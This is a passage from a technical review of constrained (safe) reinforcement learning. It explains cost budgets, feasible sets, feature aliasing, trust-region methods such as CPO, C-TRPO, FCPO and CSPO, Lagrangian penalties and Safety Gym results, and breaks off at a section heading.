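# Learned representations and safety constraints in reinforcement learning

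## Constrained reinforcement learning and the features a policy sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records the harm the agent causes. The agent must then maximise the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. The method is usually applied to robots, vehicles and power grids, where an agent trained on reward alone will take a dangerous shortcut whenever doing so increases the reward.

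Most of these agents are now neural networks. The network turns sensor readings into a list of numbers, called features, and chooses an action based on them. If two situations produce the same features but only one leads to a crash, the agent behaves identically in both, however heavy the penalty for crashing. Researchers have not settled how much of the difficulty of safe training comes from this and how much comes from causes they have studied for longer.

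### Reward, cost and the budget

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π). Most formulations multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

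The value of a state, V(s), is the expected total reward when the agent follows the policy from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward when the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function C and a limit d, the budget. With J_C(π) for the expected total cost, the problem becomes:

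maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) sets the problem up this way and allows several costs, each with its own limit. It also defines a value function and an advantage for each cost by replacing the reward with C. An action with a positive cost advantage leads to more future cost than the policy's average action in that state.

A budget on the cost states the safety requirement directly. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and training as usual would be simpler, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot tell before training which multiple corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

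The budget applies to J_C, which is an average over episodes (an episode is one run of the task from start to finish), so a single episode can exceed it. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 25. A policy meets this constraint if it spends 25 steps of every episode in a danger zone, or if it spends 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the others. Stricter constraints limit the probability that total cost passes some threshold, the average cost of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state separately. The limit on expected total cost remains the most common, and a claim that an agent "satisfies its constraint" usually means only that its average total cost is within the budget.

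### Safe now, and safe from now on

Cost records a violation when it happens, but the violation may have become unavoidable earlier. For example, a car heading for a wall can be too close to stop before it hits.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses a version of this problem with only two numbers in the state, the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The action is how hard to brake, up to some maximum, and the constraint is that the distance never drops below zero. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. It then needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. With 20 metres left, it violates no constraint, but no action can prevent the collision. With 30 metres left, it can still stop if the policy brakes hard enough. A gentler policy that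 slows the car by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres, so the car hits the obstacle.

The safe set contains the states that violate no constraint now, and a policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy will never violate one. The car is in the safe set at both 20 and 30 metres. At 20 metres it is outside every policy's feasible set, while at 30 metres it is in the feasible set of the hard-braking policy but not the gentle one. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines the largest feasible set as the states from which at least one policy stays safe forever. Yang, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that any given policy's feasible set lies within this largest set. Training can therefore enlarge a policy's feasible set only up to the physical limit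 of the brakes.

The original papers use these words in different ways. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that some papers call the feasible set the "safe set". Achiam and colleagues call a policy "feasible" if its expected cost is within budget, so a policy that sometimes crashes can be feasible if it crashes rarely enough.

Feasible and infeasible states are most alike at the edge of the feasible set, which is also where an agent most needs to tell them apart. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop if it is 26 metres from the wall, but not if it is 24 metres away.

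### From observation to action

An agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, rather than the state itself. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) describe the policy network as an encoder φ, which turns the observation into features, followed by a policy head f, which turns the features into action probabilities. If the observation is enough to identify the state, we can write the features as φ(s) and the policy as π(a|s) = f(φ(s))(a).

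The boundary between encoder and head is partly a convention, since a network is a stack of layers and can be split after any of them. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) takes the features to be the outputs of the last hidden layer, so the head is a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the features for each action.

Wherever we split the network into features and head, the action probabilities depend on the state only through φ(s). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the policy assigns the same action probabilities in both states, whatever weights the head has. If the features are close but not equal, their weighted sums will also be close unless the weights are large. Aliasing means that two different states have the same, or nearly the same, features.

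If an encoder keeps the car's distance from the wall but drops its speed, a car 30 metres away has the same features at 10 metres per second as at 20. The policy can brake hard in both cases, which wastes time at the lower speed, or gently in both, which causes a crash at the higher speed. No policy head using these features can get both cases right, even if the sensor readings include the speed.

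Aliasing can also be harmless, or even desirable. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The parts vary in specification, number and order, so there are very many possible observations. Yet the smallest encoder that still allows the agent to act perfectly has only two outputs, one for observations where the agent should accept the part and one for those where it should reject it. A richer encoder could do worse on new assembly lines, because the agent might identify which training line it is on and learn a rule specific to that line, such as rejecting the triangle when there are three objects.

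Merging states in the representation matters only if those states require different actions. This is easy to check when the right actions are known, but hard to rule out during training, when they are not yet known. Features that are good enough for the current, unsafe policy may lack information that a safer policy would need.

Feature rank is a common rough measure of how much an encoder distinguishes between states. To compute it, Moalla and colleagues pass a batch of states through the network, stack the resulting features as the rows of a matrix, and find the smallest number of independent directions that accounts for 99% of the variation. (Formally, this is the smallest k for which the k largest squared singular values make up more than 99% of the total.) In the worst cases they observed, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, outputting zero for every input, and the policy gave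 the same action probabilities in every state.

A healthy rank is weak evidence that an encoder has kept the distinctions relevant to safety. An encoder with a rank in the hundreds may still lack the one direction that represents the car's speed. A low rank is not always a fault, since the ideal encoder for the assembly line has a rank of at most two, but a fall towards zero is certainly a bad sign.

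### What a critic reads

Estimating advantages requires predictions of future reward and future cost, which come from additional networks called critics. Like the policy, a critic encodes an observation, but it outputs a single number that estimates the future reward or cost under the current policy. A critic may share the policy's encoder or have its own.

Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate encoders for the policy and critic in agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm for training policies, on a suite of video games called Procgen. With separate encoders, the critic's features carried 324% more information about which observations follow one another in time than a shared encoder's features did, and the policy's carried 96% less. The policy's features also carried 23% more information about which action the agent had taken between two observations,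 while the critic's carried 48% less.

These agents had no cost critic, so it is a guess that one would specialise in the same way. The possibility matters for safety because a cost critic with its own encoder may separate two states that the policy's encoder merges. The critic could then predict danger accurately, but the policy could not act on the prediction because it cannot tell the two states apart. Ray and colleagues, for example, used separate policy and value networks in all their experiments, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

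### One round of training

Training repeats a short cycle. The current policy first runs for a batch of steps; for the simpler robots of Ray and colleagues that was 30,000 steps, or thirty full episodes. The critics then supply a prediction of future reward and future cost for each state visited. Subtracting the prediction from what actually followed gives a rough estimate of each action's advantage, one for reward and one for cost. (Practical algorithms blend the observed outcomes with later predictions to reduce noise.)

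The algorithm next adjusts the weights of the policy network, including the encoder, so that actions with a high reward advantage become more likely and actions with a high cost advantage become less likely. Methods differ in how they balance the two. Many use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, instead imposes the budget as a constraint on every update and keeps the new policy within a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the action probabilities. The critics also train on the new data, and the updated policy collects the next batch.

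### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Many experiments in the field run on a family of simulated tasks that began with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019). A robot moves about a cluttered floor and must reach a series of goal positions, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. The robot is a simple point-like machine, a car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third, or a four-legged walker called Doggo. It incurs a cost when it enters marked hazard areas, touches fragile vases or fixed pillars, presses wrong buttons, or bumps into moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 for each step in which any of these happens. The layout changes at random every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

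Each task has an unconstrained version and two constrained versions with increasing numbers of obstacles, for 18 constrained environments in all. Ray and colleagues report the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They include the cost rate because an agent that ends up careful may have done a lot of damage while learning.

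*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite, adding a racing car, an ant-like robot, and tasks with speed limits, several agents, or camera images as the only input. The camera tasks are the most relevant to features because the encoder has to find the hazard in the pixels. In the original suite, the robot typically has lidar-style distance readings, with a separate sensor for each kind of object, so hazards and goals are already distinct in the input. Results from the lidar tasks therefore probably understate how much can go wrong in an encoder.

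The papers report constraint violations on different scales. Ji and colleagues divide reward by what unconstrained PPO earns on the same task and divide cost by the budget of 25, so a cost of 1.00 or less means compliance. On the easier constrained version of the button task with the car robot, unconstrained PPO has a cost of 16.09, or about 400 per episode. Ray and colleagues count only the cost above the budget, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's excess, so a compliant policy scores 0. Hao and colleagues report a violation rate in percent, which can't be converted to either scale. Full compliance on the first two scales still allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in every thousand, which would be unacceptable for a real car.

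### Four candidate limits

Researchers attribute unsafe behavior in trained agents to different parts of the system. Some blame the update rule, arguing that constraints fail because single updates move the policy too far or rely on poor approximations, and that better-controlled updates would keep the agent within its cost budget. Others argue that a penalty on cost is enough if its weight is right, so most failures come from poor tuning. A third view blames the cost signal, because a cost that arrives only at the moment of collision, and that training then averages over whole episodes, carries too little information about states where a collision is already unavoidable. A fourth view blames the features, because no update rule, penalty or cost signal can make a policy act differently in two states that its encoder maps to the same features, unless training first changes the encoder.

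## The view that the update rule sets the limit

If an agent is within its cost budget and its surroundings do not change, only an update to its policy can take it over budget. Researchers who look for safety in the update rule start from this fact. If training begins with a safe policy and no update can push the expected cost past the budget, then every policy the agent uses is safe, including the early ones that have learned very little. The argument needs no model of the robot or its surroundings, and the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

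Achiam and colleagues gave the idea its standard form with CPO, and one of their experiments supports it well. They rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle while constraining them to a narrower safe zone, and compared CPO with a Lagrangian method. Both methods used the same network sizes and equivalent trust regions, so they differed mainly in how each update handled the constraint. CPO brought the constraint cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. With a four-legged robot, for example, it roughly satisfied the constraint until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked.

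### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

An update rule has to judge a new policy before anyone has run it, using data from the old one. CPO starts from an identity that links the expected total cost of a new policy π′ to that of the old policy π:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from ρ′ and a from π′

Here A_C is the old policy's cost advantage, and ρ′ is the share of time the new policy spends in each state, with later steps weighted less by the discount factor γ. The new policy's extra cost is the extra cost of each of its actions, added up over the states it visits. The identity is exact and also holds for reward.

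The difficulty is ρ′, since nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it runs. CPO therefore substitutes ρ, the old policy's state distribution, from which it already has samples. (The old policy also chose the actions in those samples, so the algorithm weights each one by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the ratio of its new probability to its old one.)

Suppose the car from the previous section is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, and the old policy always brakes fully at this point. The car needs 25 metres to stop. If it skips the brakes for one control step of 0.2 seconds, it travels 4 metres and can still stop in the remaining 26. A cost advantage assumes that the old policy takes over after one action, so the cost advantage of skipping is zero. If the car skips the brakes twice in a row, it has 22 metres left and will crash. But the old policy never reaches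 the 26-metre mark at full speed, so its data include no examples of the second skip, and CPO predicts no extra cost.

The error is small if the update is small. If the new policy skips the brakes with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance of two skips in a row is 0.01. Halving that probability to 0.05 reduces the chance to 0.0025. In general, the old policy's cost advantages average to zero in every state, so the new policy's average cost advantage in a state is roughly proportional to the size of the update. The difference between ρ′ and ρ is also roughly proportional to it. The error from substituting one distribution for the other is a product of these two quantities, so halving the update cuts the error to about a quarter.

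### One CPO update

Each CPO update looks for the policy π′ that solves the following problem, with states drawn from ρ and actions from π′:

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d

and average KL(π′ ‖ π) ≤ δ

The first constraint approximates the real one by requiring the current policy's measured cost plus the predicted change to stay within the budget d. The second is the trust region, which limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. CPO averages it over the states in the old policy's data. With a limit of δ = 0.01, an update can move at most about 7 percentage points of probability between actions on average across these states, although it can change the policy far more in a rarely visited state.

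Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that is guaranteed to keep the policy within the cost budget, given exact advantages and a safe starting policy. It adds the worst possible prediction error to the surrogate cost. When γ is close to 1, that error term is so large that the policy can barely move, so they used a trust region instead.

Even the trust-region problem takes too much computation to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, which leaves a small problem that can be solved quickly. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both constraints. As part of the solution, CPO computes a penalty weight on cost from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts its weight gradually.

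Sometimes the current policy is already over budget, because training started there or an earlier update went wrong. If the trust region still contains a policy with a predicted cost within budget, the normal update can find it. Otherwise CPO ignores reward for one update and only reduces cost:

θ_new = θ − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b

Here θ stands for the network's weights, b is the gradient of the cost, and H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the weights change. The formula gives the largest step the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest.

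### What the guarantee amounts to

Achiam and colleagues prove the following limit on the cost of the new policy, as their Proposition 2:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The new policy has an average cost advantage in each state, and ε_C is the largest of these in absolute value. It measures the most that the update changes expected future cost in any one state.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the square root is about 0.141. Multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.140, and dividing by 0.01² gives 1,400. The new policy's cost can therefore exceed the budget by up to 1,400 times ε_C.

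If each unsafe step costs 1, an agent that is unsafe at every step has a discounted total cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. So unless ε_C is below about 0.07, the bound permits a higher cost than the worst possible policy could incur. A change in a single state can raise ε_C well above that. If the update in one state moves 10 percentage points of probability to an action that leads to five more unsafe steps than the action it replaces, ε_C is at least about 0.5 and the allowance is at least 700.

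The bound is so loose because it combines several worst cases. It uses the state with the largest change, even if the agent almost never visits it. It also assumes that the new policy drifts towards the states where its actions are most costly. Finally, (1 − γ) appears squared because the drift and the extra cost can each build up over an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

In practice, most changes in where a robot goes are harmless, and CPO measures the cost again after every batch. If one update overshoots, the next has less room or becomes a recovery step. This feedback probably explains CPO's good results better than the bound does. The bound is still useful because it shows that large steps, long horizons, and big changes in behaviour in any one state make an update risky.

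In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also supplemented the bound by adding a safety margin to the cost. The margin was a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to the limit without it. Part of CPO's record therefore comes from a more informative cost signal rather than from the update rule.

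### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the true cost advantages, but real agents estimate them from samples using a critic. Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO's bounds in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* and acknowledge that neither their bounds nor the original ones account for errors in these estimates.

The errors matter in practice. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the budget and overshoot it by a wide margin. The paper attributes this to noisy cost advantage estimates and to the constraint having no effect on the update until the policy is close to the budget.

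More data reduces noise, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the critic's features. If the critic's encoder drops the car's speed, for example, the critic will predict roughly the same future cost for a slow car as for a fast one. To the extent that the advantage estimates rely on this prediction, they will understate the danger of moving fast and overstate the danger of moving slowly. A smaller trust region would slow the damage from these errors but wouldn't correct them.

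The proof also does not show that a good safe policy is available. Proposition 2 holds for any set of policies that contains the current one, and CPO searches only the policies its network can express. If the policy's encoder discards information about speed, and no small change to the weights restores it, none of the candidate policies can adjust its braking to the speed. Proposition 2 still holds in that case, even for a policy that crashes, as long as the crashes are rare enough.

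Finally, the bound applies only to updates that solve the constrained problem. Proposition 2 therefore gives no guarantee for recovery steps, which are used when the current policy violates the constraint and a single update cannot reach a safe one.

### From the average cost to the worst cases

CPO limits an average, so even a perfect CPO update allows rare disasters. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO; Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the cost of the worst single step in an episode. The agent tracks the highest cost so far, and when a new step exceeds it, the algorithm counts only the excess. For example, step costs of 0, 2, 1 and 5 are counted as 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to 5, the highest cost in the episode. This turns the maximum into a sum, which CPO's style of analysis can handle.

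An earlier method from the same group limited only the average of this maximum. ASCPO limits the maximum's average plus k times its variance. This keeps the maximum below the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of any policy. The guaranteed probability is 98% when ψ = 1 and k = 7. However, the designer doesn't know ψ before training, and for a fixed k the guaranteed probability approaches zero as ψ does.

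ASCPO's guarantee assumes exact advantages and requires the largest values of several quantities over all states. These values are hard to compute, so the practical algorithm uses a trust region and simpler terms. Zhao and colleagues report that this version handles limits on single steps significantly better than earlier methods on simulated robots.

Tangri and Calliess return to the total cost of an episode but limit the probability that it exceeds a threshold ℓ. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a random quantity lands far above its mean, given only its mean μ and standard deviation σ. To keep the chance of exceeding ℓ below a level p, it is enough that

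(1/p − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ

For p = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. This rules out some policies that CPO would accept, such as the earlier example of an agent with 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten and none in the others. That agent meets a budget of 25, but the standard deviation of its cost is 75, so it fails Canary's test with ℓ = 25 by a wide margin.

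Estimating the variance requires more information than CPO uses, because the effect of a new cost on the squared total depends on how much cost came before. Canary therefore adds the running total of costs to the state. Its bound on the worst violation assumes exact advantages and has the same (1 − γ)² in the denominator as CPO's.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks with p = 0.02 and 30 training runs per method. They counted a run as safe if its average violation probability over the second half of training was at most 2%. On a four-legged robot with a limited battery, all of Canary's runs were safe. On a navigation task and a small frozen-lake grid, 87% were. With a version of CPO that constrained the violation probability directly, 0%, 0% and 7% of runs were safe on the three tasks, in that order.

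This safety came with much lower reward. On the navigation task, Canary earned 4.0, compared with 12.1 for the modified CPO and 69.0 for unconstrained PPO. The guarantee also explains less of the result than it seems to, because every run on the battery and navigation tasks settled at a policy that violated Canary's own constraint. Most of these policies were still safe by the real criterion, because Cantelli's inequality holds for every possible distribution, which makes the constraint much stricter than these tasks needed.

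### A trust region that contains only safe policies

CPO's trust region has the same shape whether the policy is far below its cost budget or about to exceed it. Milosevic and colleagues change the shape with a method called C-TRPO. It adds a term to the KL divergence, and this term grows as the predicted cost approaches the budget. A policy whose predicted cost exceeds the budget is then treated as infinitely distant, so no trust region of finite size can include it.

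Suppose the current policy's expected cost is 1 below the budget. CPO allows an update to use up this whole margin if it stays within the KL limit. With δ = 0.01 and the added term at its standard weight, C-TRPO allows the predicted cost to rise by at most about 0.14. The permitted rise shrinks with the margin, so the policy tends to move along the edge of the safe region instead of straight at it.

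The exact version of this update would never leave the safe region, but nobody can compute it because it depends on the true cost of a policy that hasn't run yet. C-TRPO instead estimates this cost as CPO does, using cost advantages from the old policy's data. If the policy still goes over budget, the algorithm only reduces cost until the cost falls to 80% of the budget, then resumes maximizing reward.

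C-TRPO's bound on the worst violation resembles CPO's and also assumes exact advantages. It is tighter than CPO's to the extent that the added term uses up part of the trust region. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that a safe policy stays safe throughout training, but only for an idealised process with infinitely small steps and exact gradients. The proof also assumes that the network can express every possible policy, which excludes the case where features merge states that need different actions.

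On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, C-TRPO earned reward competitive with the leading methods and finished within budget on the combined score, which CPO did not. It also accumulated less excess cost during training than the other high-reward methods. Reshaping the trust region has reduced the overshoot, but Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's performance still depends closely on how accurately the critic estimates the cost advantages and values.

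### Getting back under budget

CPO's update has no solution when the trust region contains no policy within budget. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (FCPO; Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a separate recovery step by letting the update exceed the budget and adding a penalty proportional to the excess. The update can then start from any policy. If the penalty is large enough, the solution matches that of the original problem whenever the original has one.

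Sun and colleagues prove that an idealised version of FCPO stays within budget if it starts there and never increases the violation if it starts over budget. The trust-region version has a weaker guarantee, CPO's bound plus any excess the update left in place. Both results assume exact advantages. The practical algorithm departs further from the theory by using PPO's clipping to keep updates small.

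FCPO met a cost limit of 25 on six of eight tasks. On a swimming robot it earned a reward of 147, compared with 39 for CPO. It exceeded the limit on the other two tasks, in which a robot must reach a series of goals among hazards, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. Sun and colleagues trained each model with one random seed and varied only the evaluation, so these scores don't show how much results vary between training runs.

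*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) starts from a Lagrangian method and adjusts the strength of its response to a violation according to how sensitive the cost is to the network's weights. If the policy is 10 over budget, the shortest step back to the limit has length 2 when the cost gradient has length 5, and length 20 when the gradient has length 0.5. A method that doesn't adjust for this difference will overshoot where the cost changes quickly and recover slowly where it changes little. CSPO aims for a fixed fraction of the shortest step and applies the correction only while the policy is over budget.

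CSPO has no counterpart to CPO's bound on total cost. Belouadah and colleagues prove only that a sufficiently small update reduces the violation if the violation is large enough. The proof uses exact gradients of the surrogate cost, and therefore exact cost advantages. They acknowledge that the method needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to obtain when costs are rare or change abruptly. A small gradient may mean either that the policy needs a larger step or that the network lacks the information to avoid the hazard, and CSPO's formula does not distinguish between these cases.

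### Where the newer updates go over budget

Belouadah and colleagues ran CSPO, CPO and C-TRPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the same software library and a cost limit of 25. On the five locomotion tasks, where the cost depends on the robot's own speed, CSPO and C-TRPO both stayed within the limit every time. The four navigation tasks were harder:

| Task | CPO: reward / cost | C-TRPO: reward / cost | CSPO: reward / cost |
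|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, point robot | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Goal, car | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Button, point robot | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Button, car | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |

C-TRPO went over the limit on three of these tasks, even though its trust region is supposed to contain only safe policies. The combined score that Milosevic and colleagues report can hide such failures, because a low cost on one task offsets a high cost on another. FCPO shows a similar split, with both of its failures on goal tasks.

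Several explanations fit this pattern. In the navigation tasks, the agent has to recognise hazards and anticipate where it is heading, so poor features would do more damage there. The agent also incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it has less warning. But rare costs also make the advantage estimates noisier, and a defender of the update-rule view could reasonably blame that noise. None of these experiments measured the features, so they cannot distinguish between the explanations.

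CSPO's results are the best evidence in the table for the update-rule view. It met the limit on all four tasks, and on the first three it also earned more reward than CPO and C-TRPO. A better update can evidently correct a cost that is a few points over the limit without reducing reward. On the car's button task, however, CSPO brought the cost down to 23.4 but earned a reward of only 0.7, compared with 10.2 for the point robot on the same kind of task. CPO and C-TRPO earned about as little and went well over the limit. The car is harder to steer, which may account for part of the gap, but none of the three update rules produced an agent that was both safe and useful on this task.

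## The view that a well-set penalty is enough

A designer can also leave the update rule alone and change what the agent maximises. With a fixed penalty on cost, that becomes

J(π) − λ × J_C(π)

The weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses for a safety violation. If a collision counts as one violation and λ is 40, the agent will risk a collision whenever the expected gain in reward is more than 40 times the added probability of one. On this view, most unsafe agents are unsafe only because λ was set wrong.

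The approach works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, adds very little computation, and scales to large networks. It also has theoretical support, because under mild conditions some value of λ recovers the best reward that any policy can earn within the budget.

### A choice between two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns 10 and has a collision probability of 0.05, or a long route, which earns 8 and has a collision probability of 0.001. A collision has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.02.

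With the penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 0.05λ and the long route 8 − 0.001λ. These are equal when λ = 2/0.049, or about 40.8. Below that weight the agent always takes the short route and exceeds the budget. Above it, the agent always takes the long route and uses only a twentieth of the budget.

The best policy within the budget mixes the two routes. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its collision probability is 0.001 + 0.049p, which reaches 0.02 when p is about 0.39. This mixture earns about 8.78 on average. At λ = 40.8, both routes are worth 7.96 after the penalty, so every mixture is optimal, and no fixed penalty makes this one the only optimal policy.

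Penalising only the cost above the budget would solve this problem. If the agent maximises J(π) − w × max(0, J_C(π) − 0.02) and w is greater than 40.8, the 39% mixture is the only optimum. Taking more risk adds more penalty than reward, while taking less gives up reward without reducing the penalty, which is already zero. Belouadah and colleagues note that only certain penalties with a kink at the budget can be exact at a finite weight, while smooth ones, such as the square of the excess, typically need an infinite weight. But the excess here depends on an average over many episodes, so the designer can't write it into the reward for a single step.

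### Why the right weight exists

In this example, the penalty recovers the best constrained reward but does not identify the best policy. Adding λ × 0.02 to the penalised value penalises the agent only for risk above the budget and rewards it for staying below. The best achievable total is then 10 at λ = 0, falls to a minimum of 8.78 at λ = 40.8, and rises to 9.9 at λ = 100. The minimum equals the constrained optimum, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero.

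Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for discounted CMDPs with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. Their proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares can be achieved by another policy. The curve of best achievable reward against the budget is therefore concave. As a result, the best policy for a given budget also maximizes the penalized reward when the penalty per unit of cost equals the curve's slope at that budget, which is called the shadow price of the constraint.

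The theorem covers all possible policies, but a network can express only some of them. Suppose that for every policy, the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in any state. Paternain and colleagues prove that the value found with the best penalty then falls short of the constrained optimum by at most

(B + λ* × B_C) × ε / (1 − γ)

Here B and B_C are the largest reward and cost in one step, and λ* is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter constraint. If B and B_C are 1, λ* is 10, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 11, out of a maximum reward of 100.

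Aliasing makes this guarantee useless, because ε is at least 1 for any network that merges two states. With the other numbers unchanged, the maximum permitted shortfall is at least 1,100. The actual shortfall may still be small if the aliasing is harmless.

Paternain and colleagues tested the effect in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter path used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when the agent could choose its action separately in every cell and the optimisation was exact. They then deliberately introduced aliasing by grouping cells and requiring the agent to behave identically throughout each group. The gap grew as the groups became coarser, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

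The assumptions can also fail in other ways. Most policy networks for robots output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that such networks cannot approximate every policy. For example, a robot with such a network might be unable to turn left 39% of the time and right otherwise, because the average of the two is straight ahead. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also gives an example with a non-zero duality gap, in which the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities only to within a range.

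### Learning the price

A Lagrangian method starts with a low weight and adjusts it after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

In the two-route example, the penalty λ never settles. Suppose η is 100 and the robot always switches at once to whichever route is better. When λ is below 40.8, the robot takes the short route, its cost is 0.03 over budget, and λ rises by 3 per update. When λ is above 40.8, the robot takes the long route, its cost is 0.019 under budget, and λ falls by 1.9 per update. Over many updates, the robot takes the short route about 39% of the time, because only that share balances the rises and falls. The average cost over training therefore meets the budget, but each individual policy is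 either unsafe or too cautious, and the designer gets whichever one training ends on.

A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, which makes the swings wider. When λ passes 40.8, the policy still mostly takes the short route, so the cost stays over budget and λ keeps rising. By the time the policy reaches the 39% mixture, λ is well above 40.8 and pushes the policy past the mixture towards the long route. The same delay occurs when λ falls.

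### PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues combined this update with PPO to make PPO-Lagrangian, which has since become a standard baseline. In the version in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO uses the following advantage in place of the usual one:

(A(s, a) − λ × A_C(s, a)) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large λ from causing very large updates. At λ = 9, for example, the reward advantage has a weight of 0.1 and the cost advantage a weight of 0.9.

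Ray and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with CPO and with a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older algorithm that uses an explicit trust region. They averaged the results over the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, scaling both reward and excess cost so that unconstrained PPO scores 1:

| Method | Reward | Cost above budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |
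| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 |

The adaptive penalties nearly met the budget, while CPO missed it by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier results of Achiam and colleagues, which they attribute to approximation errors in CPO. They also ran CPO without the learned failure predictor that had helped it in the original experiments.

The Lagrangian agents earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an unconstrained robot earns more by driving through hazards. With the four-legged Doggo, however, unconstrained PPO learned to walk and reach goals, while PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalised reward of 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05. The penalty probably stopped the robot from learning to walk, since it seems unlikely that there was almost no safe way to do these tasks.

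### Reward constrained policy optimization

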